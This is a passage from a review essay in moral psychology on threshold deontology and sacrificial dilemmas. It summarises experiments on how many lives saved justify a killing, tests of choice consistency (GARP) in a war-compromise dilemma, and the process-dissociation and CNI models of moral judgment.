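A deontologist might reply that a wise person can judge where the line falls without a formula. The paper's answer is that such judgment requires a common measure for the competing considerations. People disagree about when an emergency justifies speeding, but they know which considerations matter, because speed limits and a dash to the hospital both serve to protect life and limb. The deontologist's ban on murder is not meant to reduce deaths, so it provides no such measure. Another reply is that an exact threshold exists but nobody knows it. If it fell at Act 27, though, it is hard to imagine what further fact about 27 deaths would explain why. A deontologist could also say that murder is wrong however many lives it saves and that people sometimes have to do it anyway, but then the same question arises about when they have to.

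*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) replies that whether thresholds are an ad hoc addition depends on the more basic issue of how to understand deontology. One could also raise the objection against consequentialists who count a killing as worse than other deaths. They have to say how much worse, and counting a killing as equal to eight other deaths is no easier to defend than a threshold of eight lives.

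Whether a threshold is arbitrary hardly matters to psychologists, because people can have arbitrary thresholds. The odd verdict about pulling one more person into danger is more useful, because researchers could test for it. Suppose eight people are in danger, and someone will kill one person only to save more than eight. She could pull a ninth person into danger and then kill one to save all nine. Someone who counts a killing as 8.5 deaths would also kill one person to save nine, but she would not endanger the ninth if she thought ahead, because doing nothing would count as 8 deaths and the whole plan as 8.5. A threshold deontologist could avoid the odd verdict by refusing to count people she had endangered herself.

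### Ratios, differences and fixed thresholds

Suppose an act would kill K people and save S. Ryazanov and colleagues consider two ways to set the threshold. The act might be permissible when the ratio S/K is greater than some number r, or when the difference S − K is greater than some number T. Both conditions are weighted sums in disguise:

S/K > r is the same as S − rK > 0,

S − K > T is the same as S − K − T > 0.

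In the ratio version, each life saved counts as 1 and each person killed as −r. The difference version gives people killed and people saved equal weight and subtracts a fixed penalty for acting, like the penalty for swerving in models of the Moral Machine. Someone who follows either version makes the same choices as someone who adds up the corresponding weights. Finding the number of lives saved at which people change their answer therefore doesn't show whether they have a constraint in mind.

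The encyclopedia's "simple" threshold, by contrast, is the same for every wrong. Philosophers disagree about how to reason once the stakes pass it. If only the number of lives matters from then on, someone who drops the constraint against killing when more than eight people are in danger should be willing to kill 999 people to save 1,000.

The table shows how many lives an act would have to save before each of four people accepted it. All four refuse to kill one person to save eight.

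| Reason for refusing | Killing 1 | Killing 10 | Killing 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person killed counts as 8 saved | More than 8 | More than 80 | More than 800 |
| Equal weights and a fixed penalty of 7 | More than 8 | More than 17 | More than 107 |
| Constraint that lapses above 8 people in danger, then ordinary counting | More than 8 | More than 10 | More than 100 |
| Absolute constraint | Never | Never | Never |

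An experiment can't distinguish between the first three people if the number killed is always one, so it has to vary that number as well as the number saved.

If there is a real threshold, the number of lives saved should also make no difference below it. With the footbridge weights from the start of this report, where the break-even point is eight lives, the logit rule gives a 0.2% chance of pushing the man to save two people and a 27% chance of pushing him to save seven. Someone under a constraint should refuse just as often at seven as at two. But a very consistent weigher will also refuse almost every time. If all her weights were ten times as large, she would push to save seven less than once in 20,000 times.

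### Killing one, ten or ninety-nine

Ryazanov and colleagues tested these ideas on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. In their first study, each of 110 people read one story about Harry, who has a plan to save people from a terrorist attack. The plan works only if a bystander dies or, in one version, if 99 people die. Participants rated whether Harry should carry it out, from −5 (very confident he should not) to 5 (very confident he should). The researchers counted any rating above zero as favouring the plan.

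Study 2a used the same story with 135 new participants and kept the ratio at two people saved for each person killed. Study 2b kept that ratio but changed the story. In the new story, someone has accidentally fired a missile at a house, and Bob can destroy the missile with a rocket whose explosion will kill people in a field below.

| Killed | Saved | Harry, Study 1 | Harry, Study 2a | Missile, Study 2b |
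|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 100 | 27% | | |
| 1 | 2 | 48% | 49% | 80% |
| 10 | 20 | | 48% | 80% |
| 100 | 200 | | 59% | 77% |
| 1 | 100 | 80% | | |

In Study 1, average ratings rose from −2.2 to 0.1 to 2.2 as the ratio increased. Both increases were statistically significant, although the difference between 27% and 48% was not. Studies 2a and 2b found no significant effect of the net number of lives saved, but they were only large enough to detect a fairly big effect.

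The results fit the difference version poorly. Killing 99 to save 100 and killing one to save two both gain one life, yet people rated them differently. Killing 100 to save 200 gains one more life than killing one to save 100, but fewer people favoured it. The simple threshold version fits no better if people simply count lives above the threshold. In Study 1, 100 people were in danger both when one person had to die and when 99 did. Anyone who dropped the constraint against killing once 100 lives were at stake should have accepted both plans, but 80% accepted killing one person and only 27% accepted killing 99.

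That leaves the ratio of people saved to people killed, which Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues suggest in *Trolley Problems Reimagined* may also be the rational measure, because killing 100 people to save 200 looks like a hundred separate choices to kill one and save two. Someone with a fixed penalty of 7 would refuse each of those choices but accept all of them together.

Ryazanov and colleagues conclude that threshold deontology is the only theory consistent with all the judgments. But the best-fitting version is equivalent to giving a killed life r times the weight of a saved one. In a rival account by Cohen and Ahn (2016), people choose whatever has the most value to them personally. Ryazanov and colleagues say threshold deontology better explains why people treat doing harm as worse than allowing it, but a heavier weight on killing would also explain this.

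Nelkin and colleagues argue that someone who gives killing extra weight should still accept the plan whenever it saves more people than it kills, because two killings by terrorists are worse than one by Harry, even if killing is especially bad. As in Nozick's case of killing one person to stop three murders, this rules out an extra weight on all killings, but not an extra weight on killings the agent commits himself. The argument is also weaker in the missile story, where the people in the house would die in an accident.

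A single set of weights for everybody nearly reproduces the percentages for Harry's plan. If each life saved adds 0.012 to the score and each person killed subtracts 0.024, the logit rule predicts that 24% will kill 99 to save 100, 76% will kill one to save 100, and 50% will act whenever the plan saves twice as many people as it kills. But in a fourth version in Study 1, the plan had only a 2% chance of killing the bystander and would save two people. The same weights predict that 51% would accept this plan, whereas 81% did. The missile story is a problem for any linear logit model of this kind. If 80% will kill one to save two, the score must be about 1.4. When both numbers are ten times as large, the score should be 14 and practically everyone should act, but the figure stayed at 80%.

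The pattern makes more sense if each person has their own r. The share who act then depends only on the ratio. About a quarter of the people in Study 1 would have an r of about one or less, another fifth between about one and two, and a further third between two and 100. All of them could be weighing lives but giving different weights to killing.

Some may even be utilitarians who doubt the plan. Ryazanov and colleagues cite evidence that readers often replace a stated certainty with a lower estimate of their own. A utilitarian who gives the plan a 95% chance of working expects it to save 95 people out of 100, and so should refuse to kill 99. More generally, if killing K people is certain but saving S people has a probability q of working, a utilitarian acts when qS > K. Such a person has a threshold of 1/q for the ratio S/K, even with no special objection to killing.

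The story mattered about as much as the number of lives saved. With two lives saved for each one lost, 49% favoured Harry's plan and 80% favoured firing the rocket. Ryazanov and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that people are more willing to act in concrete situations than in abstract ones. But the stories also differ in how the victims die. Harry's plan requires the bystander's death, while the deaths in the field are a side effect of the rocket.

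### The people who refused at a hundred to one

The 20% who did not favour killing one to save a hundred were six people out of 30, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 38%. Some may have been absolutists. Others may have had a threshold above 100 lives, or weighed one killing more heavily than 100 lives saved. Some may have expected the plan to fail or objected to the question. Anyone who chose the midpoint of the scale because they couldn't decide also counted as refusing.

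An absolutist who tolerates small risks would refuse to kill the bystander for certain but might accept a 2% chance of killing him. If most of the six were like that, fewer people should have refused the plan with a 2% risk. Five out of 27 refused it, which is almost the same share. This is only weak evidence that most of the six were not like that, because the groups are so small.

Because each person judged only one case, the study cannot show anyone's threshold. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so the difference between people asked about one death for two lives and people asked about one death for a hundred shows that the number of lives saved affects answers. But the percentages would be the same whether each person has a sharp cutoff in a different place or everyone becomes gradually more willing to accept the death as the ratio rises.

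### Uncertain deaths and unnecessary killings

Studies 3 and 4 used the missile story again, with more than 600 people each. Ryazanov and colleagues defined the expected ratio as the expected number saved divided by the expected number killed. In Study 3, they kept this ratio at 1.25, 2 or 5 while varying the chance that the explosion would kill anyone. For example, to save five people, Bob might have to kill one for certain or take a 1% chance of killing 100. In Study 4, the deaths in the field were certain, and the researchers varied the chance that the missile would hit its target. Both studies measured the percentage of participants who thought Bob should fire.

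| Expected ratio | Deaths in the field certain, Study 3 | 1% chance of deaths in the field, Study 3 | Missile certain to hit, Study 4 | 1% chance that missile hits, Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 64% | 78% | 72% | 27% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 87% | 50% |
| 5 | 86% | 92% | 93% | 44% |

Study 3 found no significant effect of the probability of harm. If many people followed a rule that tolerated a 1% risk of killing but forbade certain killing, acceptance should have been much higher in the 1% column. At a ratio of five, it could not have been much higher, because 86% accepted even certain deaths. At a ratio of 1.25, where a larger increase was possible, acceptance was 14 points higher in the 1% column, but each group had only about 40 people.

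In Study 4, 93% of people would kill one person to save five who would certainly die without the rocket, but only 44% would do so to save 500 people from a 1% risk of death. A weighted model that multiplies the number of lives by the probability of death predicts no difference. The model could explain the difference if each additional life saved counted for less, so that saving 500 people was less than 100 times as good as saving five. But if the same were true of lives lost, people in Study 3 should have been much more willing to take a 1% chance of killing 400 people than to kill four for certain. A model that discounts additional lives in the same way for lives saved and lives lost therefore can't easily explain both results.

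Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the result of Study 4 to risk aversion about benefits. They also suggest a deontological explanation, in which people have a strict duty not to kill but more freedom in how they help others. A simpler possibility is that people find it especially hard to accept that Bob will almost certainly have killed someone for nothing when the chance that the missile hits is 1%.

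Yeo's *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences* gives some reason to doubt that people are generally averse to risk when lives are at stake. In one case, a ship's captain can save 45 of 50 people for certain or take a 90% chance of saving all 50. Participants said whether the captain had to choose the certain rescue, had to choose the gamble, or could choose either. The fewest participants said the captain had to choose the certain rescue, although the differences between answers could have been due to chance, and about half of the 400 people recruited failed an attention check.

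Yeo also objects to asking how confident people are that someone "should" act, because a high rating could mean that he must act or only that he may. The same ambiguity affects any study of thresholds. On Moore's view, passing the threshold may make a killing permissible without making it a duty, and the missile studies don't show which of the two judgments participants were making.

### Larger stakes and catastrophes

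Many threshold deontologists place the threshold much higher than 100 lives. The philosopher Charles Fried wrote in 1978 that killing an innocent person might be necessary to save a whole nation, and that the usual categories of right and wrong no longer apply in such a case. Fried thus treats catastrophe as a separate category, whereas in a weighted model it differs only in the number of lives at stake.

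In *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, Bartels (2008) gave 71 students 14 dilemmas in which harming one person would save others. Six people were at risk in the standard versions and 20 in the "catastrophe" versions. Other versions kept the number at six but described the harm more vividly. Bartels scored answers from 0 (firmly refusing to act) to 1 (firmly willing to act).

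The average rose from 0.45 to 0.54 when 20 people were at risk, and 48 of the 71 students were more willing to act. It rose from 0.10 to 0.27 in the footbridge case, but only from 0.73 to 0.77 in the switch case. The vivid descriptions, which added a few words about the victim's suffering, lowered the overall average to 0.37, a change nearly as large as the one produced by 14 more lives. Students who agreed more strongly with principles such as never harming another person were less willing to act, but the correlation was modest (−0.32).

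Each student answered all 14 dilemmas, but never saw the same one with both six and 20 people at risk. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of numbers with the far larger differences between stories. Some dilemmas were also not strictly sacrificial. In one, villagers are hiding from soldiers in a cellar, and the soldiers will kill them all unless someone smothers a crying baby. The baby would die either way, so even someone with a strict rule against killing might see this as different from killing a person who would otherwise live.

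Ryazanov and colleagues make the same complaint about some of the scenarios used by Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014), who also found more utilitarian judgments when acting would save more people. Those results are still evidence that the number of lives saved affects judgments, but they are weaker evidence that saving more people can outweigh an objection to killing someone who would otherwise be safe.

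According to Bartels, Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon (2006) told participants that a virus would kill billions of people unless someone pushed a man off a footbridge. They asked whether pushing him would break a moral rule and whether it would be wrong, all things considered. Although 68% said that it would break a rule, only 24% said that it would be wrong, so at least 44% must have thought that it would break a rule without being wrong overall.

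This is closer to what a threshold deontologist believes than anything a yes-or-no choice can show, because it separates the rule from the verdict. It isn't proof, since someone who only weighs lives may also know that society has a rule against killing and report that rule. If the 24% assigned a constant value to each life, their weight on killing would have to be in the billions to explain their answers. At least some of them more plausibly follow an absolute rule, although others may have rejected the story or doubted that one man's death could stop a virus.

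A newer experiment kept the numbers fixed and changed the severity of the harm. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) asked 94 English participants, and then a Chinese sample, about the switch and footbridge cases. The train would either kill everyone it hit or injure them without lasting effects. In both countries, people were no more willing to injure one person to spare five from injury than to kill one to save five.

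A ratio rule predicts this because reducing the harm on both sides by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged. A threshold that falls as the wrong becomes less serious also predicts it. A fixed penalty for pushing doesn't fit, because it would be larger relative to the harms when only injuries were at stake. An absolute rule against harming anyone as a means would also give the same answer in both versions, so the result narrows down the kind of weight people might use but doesn't show that they use one.

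### Finding one person's threshold

A better experiment would ask each person about many combinations of numbers. Researchers could set the number killed at one, ten and 100, and for each, raise the number saved from just above the number killed to several million. The points at which someone changed her answer would show which row of the earlier table she fits. Suppose she needs more than eight lives saved to justify one killing. If she needs more than 80 to justify ten killings, she is using a ratio. If 18 is enough for ten killings but 17 is too few, she is using a fixed penalty. Someone who refuses even at several million may be an absolutist. If she is not, she gives killing a far greater weight than Ryazanov and colleagues could have detected.

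Researchers would need to repeat questions to find out whether numbers matter below the threshold. If the weigher with a break-even point of eight lives answers ten questions about saving seven, she has a 96% chance of accepting at least once, compared with about 10% for a person with a constraint who accepts by mistake once in a hundred times. If people answer too consistently for this to work, researchers could compare their confidence ratings. A weigher should become less sure of her refusal as the number approaches eight, whereas someone whose constraint still applies has no reason to become less sure, unless she is unsure at what number it lapses.

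The researchers would also have to ask participants how likely they thought the plan was to work, and whether they thought acting was required or merely allowed. Otherwise a utilitarian who doubted the plan would work could look like a threshold deontologist. The researchers could also include cases where saving people harms nobody, to check that participants read the numbers.

Asking one person so many questions has a drawback, because a series in which only the numbers change encourages people to think about the numbers. In Bartels's later studies, participants judged policies that did harm to prevent greater harm. Those who endorsed strict moral rules approved less of doing harm when participants judged one decision at a time, but when participants saw both decisions together, only the total harm affected their approval. Mixing the questions with unrelated dilemmas and spreading them over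 several days would reduce this problem. Researchers could also compare each person's first answer with her later ones to see whether the series had changed her mind.

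## Dilemmas that allow a compromise, and tests of consistency

Most sacrificial dilemmas have only two answers, such as pushing the man or leaving him alone, so someone who thinks that both the victim and the people in danger have a claim can't act on both claims. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) wrote a dilemma that also allows answers in between. They tested whether people would choose those answers, and whether each person's choices would be consistent over a long series of questions.

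### The war dilemma

Countries A and B have been at war for years, and A is now certain to win. If A fights on with conventional weapons, almost no civilians will die, but millions of soldiers will, about half from each side. If A bombs B's cities instead, civilians will die, but B will surrender sooner and fewer soldiers will die. A can also combine the two strategies. Participants, who are not citizens of either country, choose the outcome that feels morally right to them.

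In one scenario, 6 million soldiers will die if A doesn't bomb, and killing 4 million civilians would save them all. Participants have five options.

| Civilians killed | Soldiers killed | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 million | 6 million |
| 1 million | 5 million | 6 million |
| 2 million | 3 million | 5 million |
| 3 million | 2 million | 5 million |
| 4 million | 0 | 4 million |

Psychologists usually call the first option deontological and the last one utilitarian. The three in between are compromise judgments because they partly satisfy both values. A's army goes on killing soldiers even under the first option, so a person with a constraint against killing anyone would object to all five. The dilemma therefore tests only a narrower rule against killing civilians.

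The 1,745 participants were American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2016. Each answered 21 scenarios in random order, with 2 to 7 million soldiers and 1 to 6 million civilians at risk. Killing one civilian saved 1.17 to 7 soldiers, so bombing as much as possible always minimized total deaths. Six scenarios offered only the two extremes, and the other 15 also offered one to five compromises.

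Everyone then answered the same 21 scenarios again with one fact changed. In the baseline version, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were fighting against their will. In the changed version, 845 people read that the civilians supported the war, and the remaining 900 read that the soldiers had volunteered. The study was partly designed to test whether people would put more of the harm on those who had consented to the war.

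### How two choices can contradict each other

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) tests whether a series of choices could come from one ranking of outcomes. The test requires an assumption about what people want, because someone who thought all outcomes equally good could choose anything without contradicting herself. Guzmán and colleagues assume that saving more soldiers is better if no more civilians die, and that sparing more civilians is better if no more soldiers die.

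Suppose a woman faces the scenario in the table and chooses to kill all 4 million civilians. In another scenario, 7 million soldiers are at risk and killing 2 million civilians would save them all. This time she kills no civilians and lets the soldiers die.

Her first choice spares no civilians and saves 6 million soldiers. She could have spared 2 million civilians and saved 3 million soldiers, so she must consider her choice at least as good as that alternative. That alternative is better than sparing 2 million civilians and saving no soldiers. Her first choice therefore implies that sparing no civilians and saving 6 million soldiers is better than sparing 2 million civilians and saving no soldiers.

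Her second choice implies the opposite. She spares 2 million civilians when she could have saved 7 million soldiers, which is better than saving 6 million, so her choices violate GARP. She was willing to kill civilians when each death saved one and a half soldiers, but not when each death saved three and a half.

Contradictions can also involve three or more scenarios. In an example from the supplement to Guzmán and colleagues' paper, three choices link five outcomes in a loop, which implies that each outcome is better than itself and every other outcome. They count this as 15 violations, one for each of the ten pairs and one for each of the five outcomes. One careless answer can therefore add many violations, and the maximum for the 21 scenarios is 152.

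### What people chose

Most people (1,237, or 71%) compromised in at least one of their two versions. Another 367 gave the same extreme answer to all 42 questions, and the remaining 141 gave only extreme answers but switched between them. Accidental answers can't explain the compromises, because in every version 85% of those who compromised did so at least three times, and the average was 8.8 times in 15 opportunities.

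Participants also saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more soldiers. This held even in the six scenarios with only two options, which fits the earlier experiments on the number of lives saved.

The table shows how often people's choices in the baseline version violated GARP, compared with several kinds of simulated participant.

| | No violations | Median number of violations |
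|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 0 |
| Random answers | About 0% | 61 |
| Answers drawn from different participants | About 0% | 45 |
| Consistent answers with one random slip | 39% | 1 |
| Extreme answers with random compromises | 39% | 3 |

In the other two versions, 77% and 78% of participants had no violations. This is good evidence that most of them were consistent, because random answers almost never pass the test.

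The other benchmarks are less demanding than they may seem. The simulated participants with a median of 45 violations respond to the number of soldiers saved exactly as the whole sample did, but each of their 21 answers can come from a different person. If real participants disagreed with each other, these combined answers would be inconsistent even if every real participant were perfectly consistent. Having fewer violations than the simulated participants therefore shows that people's answers are more consistent with their own other answers than with those of other people.

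### Consent and the weight on civilians

To see how consent changed people's priorities, Guzmán and colleagues fitted a function to the average answer in each scenario. If c is the number of civilians spared and s the number of soldiers saved, an outcome's rightness is

v = α^(1/σ) c^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) s^((σ−1)/σ).

The weight on civilians is α, and the weight on soldiers is 1 − α. The other parameter, σ, measures how strongly choices respond when a civilian death saves more soldiers. Unlike a simple weighted sum, this function can favour compromises, because each additional life saved on one side adds less than the one before.

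The estimates of σ were all close to 2. If σ is exactly 2, the function becomes

v = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s),

and the best outcome always has α/(1 − α) soldiers dying for each civilian killed, however many soldiers a civilian death saves. The last column of the table uses this ratio, adjusted for the actual estimates of σ.

| Version | Weight on civilians (α) | Soldiers who die for each civilian killed |
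|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war, soldiers drafted | 0.49 | About 1 |
| Civilians opposed the war, soldiers drafted | 0.61 | About 1.6 |
| Civilians opposed the war, soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 4 to 5 |

The shift from 0.49 to 0.80 is evidence that people don't value a civilian's life at a fixed rate. Individual answers also moved in the expected direction. When one group became willing participants, 69% of people never changed an answer in a way that killed more of the unwilling group. The 367 people who never changed their answers passed this test automatically, but 62% of the others also passed.

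The averages include people who never compromised, so the weights need not describe any one person in the sample.

### Emotion, reasoning and a ban that cannot bend

Guzmán and colleagues present their results as evidence against the dual-process theory of moral judgment, which the psychologist Joshua Greene developed to explain why people treat the switch and footbridge cases differently. According to the review *Moral judgment as information processing* (2015), Greene's theory holds that intuitive emotional responses drive deontological judgments, while controlled reasoning supports judgments that promote the greater good. In the footbridge case, the thought of pushing the man triggers a negative emotional response, while reasoning favours sacrificing one person to save five.

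Fiery Cushman and Greene went further in 2012, suggesting that such dilemmas feel intractable because the alarm produces demands that people can't weigh against other values. Guzmán and colleagues quote them as contrasting "absolute demands" with "fungible preferences". Cushman and Greene called the idea speculative and asked for an empirical test.

The war dilemma is a reasonable test of this proposal. A compromise that kills 1 million civilians breaks a ban on killing civilians, just as a plan that kills 4 million does, and it also fails to save as many people as possible. If the ban were non-negotiable and the only competing consideration were the number of lives saved, nobody should judge a compromise to be right. Most participants did, often and consistently, so the proposal does not explain how most people judged this case.

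The result does not show that people would treat the ban as negotiable in smaller cases. Millions of soldiers were at risk in every scenario, and a threshold deontologist may think a catastrophe on this scale suspends the ordinary rule. Someone who would kill 1 million civilians to end a war might still refuse to kill one bystander to save seven people.

It also leaves much of Greene's theory intact. In *On the Wrong Track*, Kahane (2012) separates the theory's claim that automatic processing produces deontological judgments from its claim that controlled processing produces utilitarian ones. Either claim could be true without the other, and neither implies that the emotional response can't be weighed.

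Greene replied to the study in a 2023 letter to the same journal, arguing that his theory leaves room for compromises. According to *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023), he said the theory allows people to respond to the number of lives at stake. He also cited a 2014 paper by Amitai Shenhav and Greene in which people combine emotional aversion and a utilitarian assessment into an overall moral judgment.

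Cosmides and colleagues answered that Greene had missed their main point, which was that no version of his theory explains compromises that also satisfy GARP. Responding to the number of lives is not enough, since the patchwork participants also responded to it and had a median of 45 GARP violations. They added that the 2014 paper never discusses compromises and doesn't specify how many civilians someone should be willing to kill, or how the mind would find the best option.

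They are right that the theory lacks this detail, but wrong that it can't be supplied. Suppose emotional aversion and the number of lives saved both contribute to a single score for each option, and people choose the option with the highest score. As long as the score rises whenever more lives are saved on either side, their choices will satisfy GARP. This revised theory could make the same predictions as the one Guzmán and colleagues favour. The disagreement would then be about whether emotion and reasoning supply the inputs, and the war dilemma provides no evidence on that. Greene has since moved away from a simple contrast between fast and slow thinking. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), he cites studies of people with brain lesions as the most notable evidence for two distinct processes, but accepts that the theory needs revision.

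### A simple rule that passes the test

Guzmán and colleagues propose a rival theory, that the mind has a "moral trade-off system" shaped by natural selection. This system unconsciously weights the conflicting values, works out which options are available and finds the one that is most right. They argue that conscious reasoning could not produce consistent compromises, because a person would have to remember up to 435 relations between outcomes and check every new answer against them. They also claim that no inflexible rule could produce such compromises.

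At least one simple rule can produce compromises without violating GARP. Suppose someone always chooses the option in which the numbers of dead soldiers and dead civilians are closest, and spares more civilians if two options are equally close. In the 21 scenarios, she would make 14 compromises and never violate GARP. She wouldn't need to remember her earlier answers or ask which outcome was best overall.

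Some participants may have used a rule like this. When the civilians had supported the war, the fitted function gave nearly equal deaths on both sides. In the other versions, it gave a nearly fixed ratio that favoured civilians. The function describes averages, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it weakens the argument that consistent compromises must come from unconscious optimization. The simulated participants who made extreme choices and random compromises don't test this explanation, because a person following a rule doesn't compromise at random.

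People can also satisfy GARP deliberately by avoiding compromises. Guzmán and colleagues mention an earlier study of consumer choice in which researchers could not use economists as a comparison group because many had picked the same extreme option every time. Those economists later admitted that they wanted to avoid "embarrassing" violations.

### What GARP cannot distinguish

A person who spares every civilian in all 21 scenarios passes GARP perfectly. Guzmán and colleagues represent her with the function v = c, which puts zero weight on soldiers. They represent someone who always saves every soldier with v = s, which puts zero weight on civilians, and note that other functions could produce the same choices.

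It is odd to say that someone who refuses to bomb civilians gives soldiers' lives zero weight. She may care a great deal about soldiers and would presumably save them if nobody else had to die. The experiment doesn't test this, because no scenario has two options with the same number of civilian deaths. In their supplement, Guzmán and colleagues instead describe her as following a rule to spare as many civilians as possible and then, among the options that do so, to save as many soldiers as possible. This is lexical priority, which they say no well-behaved rightness function can represent.

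Both descriptions fit her answers, and so does an ordinary trade-off. If she counts each civilian as eight soldiers, she will also spare every civilian in every scenario, because a civilian death never saves more than seven soldiers. Someone who counts each civilian as fewer than 1.17 soldiers will save every soldier. People with weights in between will switch from sparing every civilian to saving every soldier at some number of soldiers saved per civilian death, just as they would if they followed a ratio threshold.

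More scenarios of the same kind would not solve the problem. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that any finite set of choices that satisfies GARP could have come from maximizing a continuous utility function, as long as the available options form linear budgets. In the war dilemma, scenario i has a linear budget if A can choose any combination with

c/C_i + s/S_i = 1,

where C_i and S_i are the numbers of civilians and soldiers at risk.

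Afriat's proof constructs the function from the choices themselves. Let x_i be the outcome a person chose in scenario i, and let p_i(x) be the value of c/C_i + s/S_i for any outcome x. If the choices satisfy GARP, there are numbers u_i and positive numbers λ_i such that, for every pair of scenarios,

u_j ≤ u_i + λ_i (p_i(x_j) − 1).

The utility of any outcome x is then the smallest value of

u_i + λ_i (p_i(x) − 1)

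across all the scenarios. This function is continuous, rises as more people survive, and is never higher for another available option than for the one the person chose.

The theorem covers the choices of someone with lexical priorities. No continuous function can reproduce that person's ranking of every conceivable outcome, but a continuous function can always reproduce the finite list of choices that an experimenter records. The options in the study were rounded to the nearest million, so they didn't form exact lines. But with only 29 outcomes, an analyst can still assign numbers to them that fit the choices of anyone who passed the consistency test.

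The 367 people who never changed their answer therefore include everyone who might have followed an absolute rule against bombing civilians without slipping. They make up 21% of the sample, but some of them always bombed as much as possible, and others may have given civilians a weight above seven. This group also excludes anyone who followed the rule but made a careless mistake. If people with an absolute rule chose the wrong option 1% of the time, about a third of them would make at least one mistake in 42 questions. The true share would then be about 32% if all 367 followed the rule, and lower if some didn't.

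## Scores for sensitivity to consequences and to norms

A woman who refuses to push the man off the footbridge may be obeying a norm against killing. Or she may care very little whether the five workers live, or have a general dislike of intervening that would lead her to refuse even if no norm were at stake. Similarly, a woman who is willing to push him may be concerned for the five or indifferent to killing. Psychologists have tried to separate these possibilities by giving people several versions of each dilemma and calculating scores from the pattern of answers.

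### Process dissociation

In 2013, Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied a method called process dissociation to moral dilemmas. Each pair of dilemmas involves the same harmful act, which a norm forbids, but the act produces the better outcome in one dilemma and the worse outcome in the other.

A dilemma from a later paper, *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (2017), illustrates the method. A police officer can torture a suspect who is accused of either kidnapping children or stealing paintings. *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (Gawronski, Conway and colleagues, 2020) reports that 65.7% of the people in the first study accepted torture in the kidnapping case and 16.4% in the paintings case.

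Process dissociation assumes that with probability U a person chooses whatever produces the better outcome. If she doesn't, then with probability D she refuses to do the harm, and otherwise she does it. This gives

P(refuse when harm produces the better outcome) = (1 − U)D,

P(refuse when harm produces the worse outcome) = U + (1 − U)D.

Subtracting the first from the second gives U, the "utilitarian" score, and D, the "deontological" score, follows:

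U = 0.836 − 0.343 = 0.493,

D = 0.343 / (1 − 0.493) = 0.68.

These scores could come from a group in which 49% always choose the better outcome, 34% always refuse to torture and 16% always agree to it. They could also come from a group of identical people who each switch between the three responses in those proportions.

With two scores, researchers can find traits that raise both. In a debate with Kahane about what dilemmas can tell us, published in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Conway reports that people who care a great deal about being moral tend to score high on both. Most such findings disappear in ordinary sacrificial dilemmas because the two tendencies favor opposite choices.

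Process dissociation can't identify a general reluctance to act, however. Someone who never acts in any dilemma gets a U of 0 and a D of 1, the same scores as someone who refuses torture on principle.

### The CNI model

In the 2017 paper, Gawronski and four co-authors added two versions in which the norm favours acting. In these, someone else is about to cause the harm and the participant can prevent it. The four versions of the torture dilemma are as follows.

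| Possible action | Suspect accused of | Consequences favour | Norm favours | Accepted acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture the suspect | Kidnapping | Acting | Not acting | 66% |
| Torture the suspect | Theft | Not acting | Not acting | 16% |
| Report your partner to stop him torturing the suspect | Theft | Acting | Acting | 68% |
| Report your partner to stop him torturing the suspect | Kidnapping | Not acting | Acting | 44% |

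The CNI model, named after consequences, norms and inaction, describes each answer with a tree of up to three steps. With probability C, the answer follows the consequences. If it doesn't, then with probability N it follows the norm. If neither decides the matter, the person chooses inaction with probability I and action with probability 1 − I. Let g = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I), the chance of reaching the end of the tree and acting. The probabilities of accepting the action in the four versions, in the order of the table, are

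C + g,

g,

C + (1 − C)N + g,

(1 − C)N + g.

The researchers fitted the model to six dilemmas together. In the first study, which had 201 participants, average acceptance rates for the four versions were 51%, 29%, 68% and 49%. Better consequences raised acceptance by 22 points when the norm opposed acting and by 19 when it favoured acting, so C is about 0.20. Changing the norm to favour acting raised acceptance by 17 and 20 points, so (1 − C)N is about 0.18 and N is about 0.23. The remaining answers divide almost evenly between action and inaction, so I is about 0.5.

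The paper reports four comparisons, each run twice. In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between the two groups.

| Groups compared | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, women | 0.19, 0.22 | 0.15, 0.33* | 0.48, 0.56* |
| Repeated | 0.16, 0.23* | 0.26, 0.40* | 0.46, 0.53* |
| Low, high mental load | 0.21, 0.18 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.47, 0.52* |
| Repeated | 0.21, 0.17 | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.46, 0.55* |
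| "Is it acceptable?", "Would you do it?" | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.39, 0.33 | 0.48, 0.61* |
| Repeated | 0.23, 0.22 | 0.32, 0.23* | 0.44, 0.58* |
| Low, high psychopathy | 0.25, 0.20 | 0.25, 0.12* | 0.57, 0.53 |
| Repeated | 0.27, 0.13* | 0.36, 0.00* | 0.59, 0.53* |

In these studies, mental load (a second task that competes for attention) mainly made people less willing to act. Supporters of the dual-process theory had argued instead that load makes people less utilitarian by interfering with their reasoning about costs and benefits.

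The psychopathy result helps explain why people with psychopathic traits accept more sacrifices in ordinary dilemmas even though they are not thought to care more about the greater good. With the scores from the repeated study, the model predicts that 54% of the high-psychopathy group and 46% of the low group will accept a harm that produces the better outcome. When the harm makes the outcome worse, it predicts 41% and 19%. The high-psychopathy group is more willing to do harm in both cases and responds less to whether the harm improves the outcome.

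### Baron and Goodwin's objections

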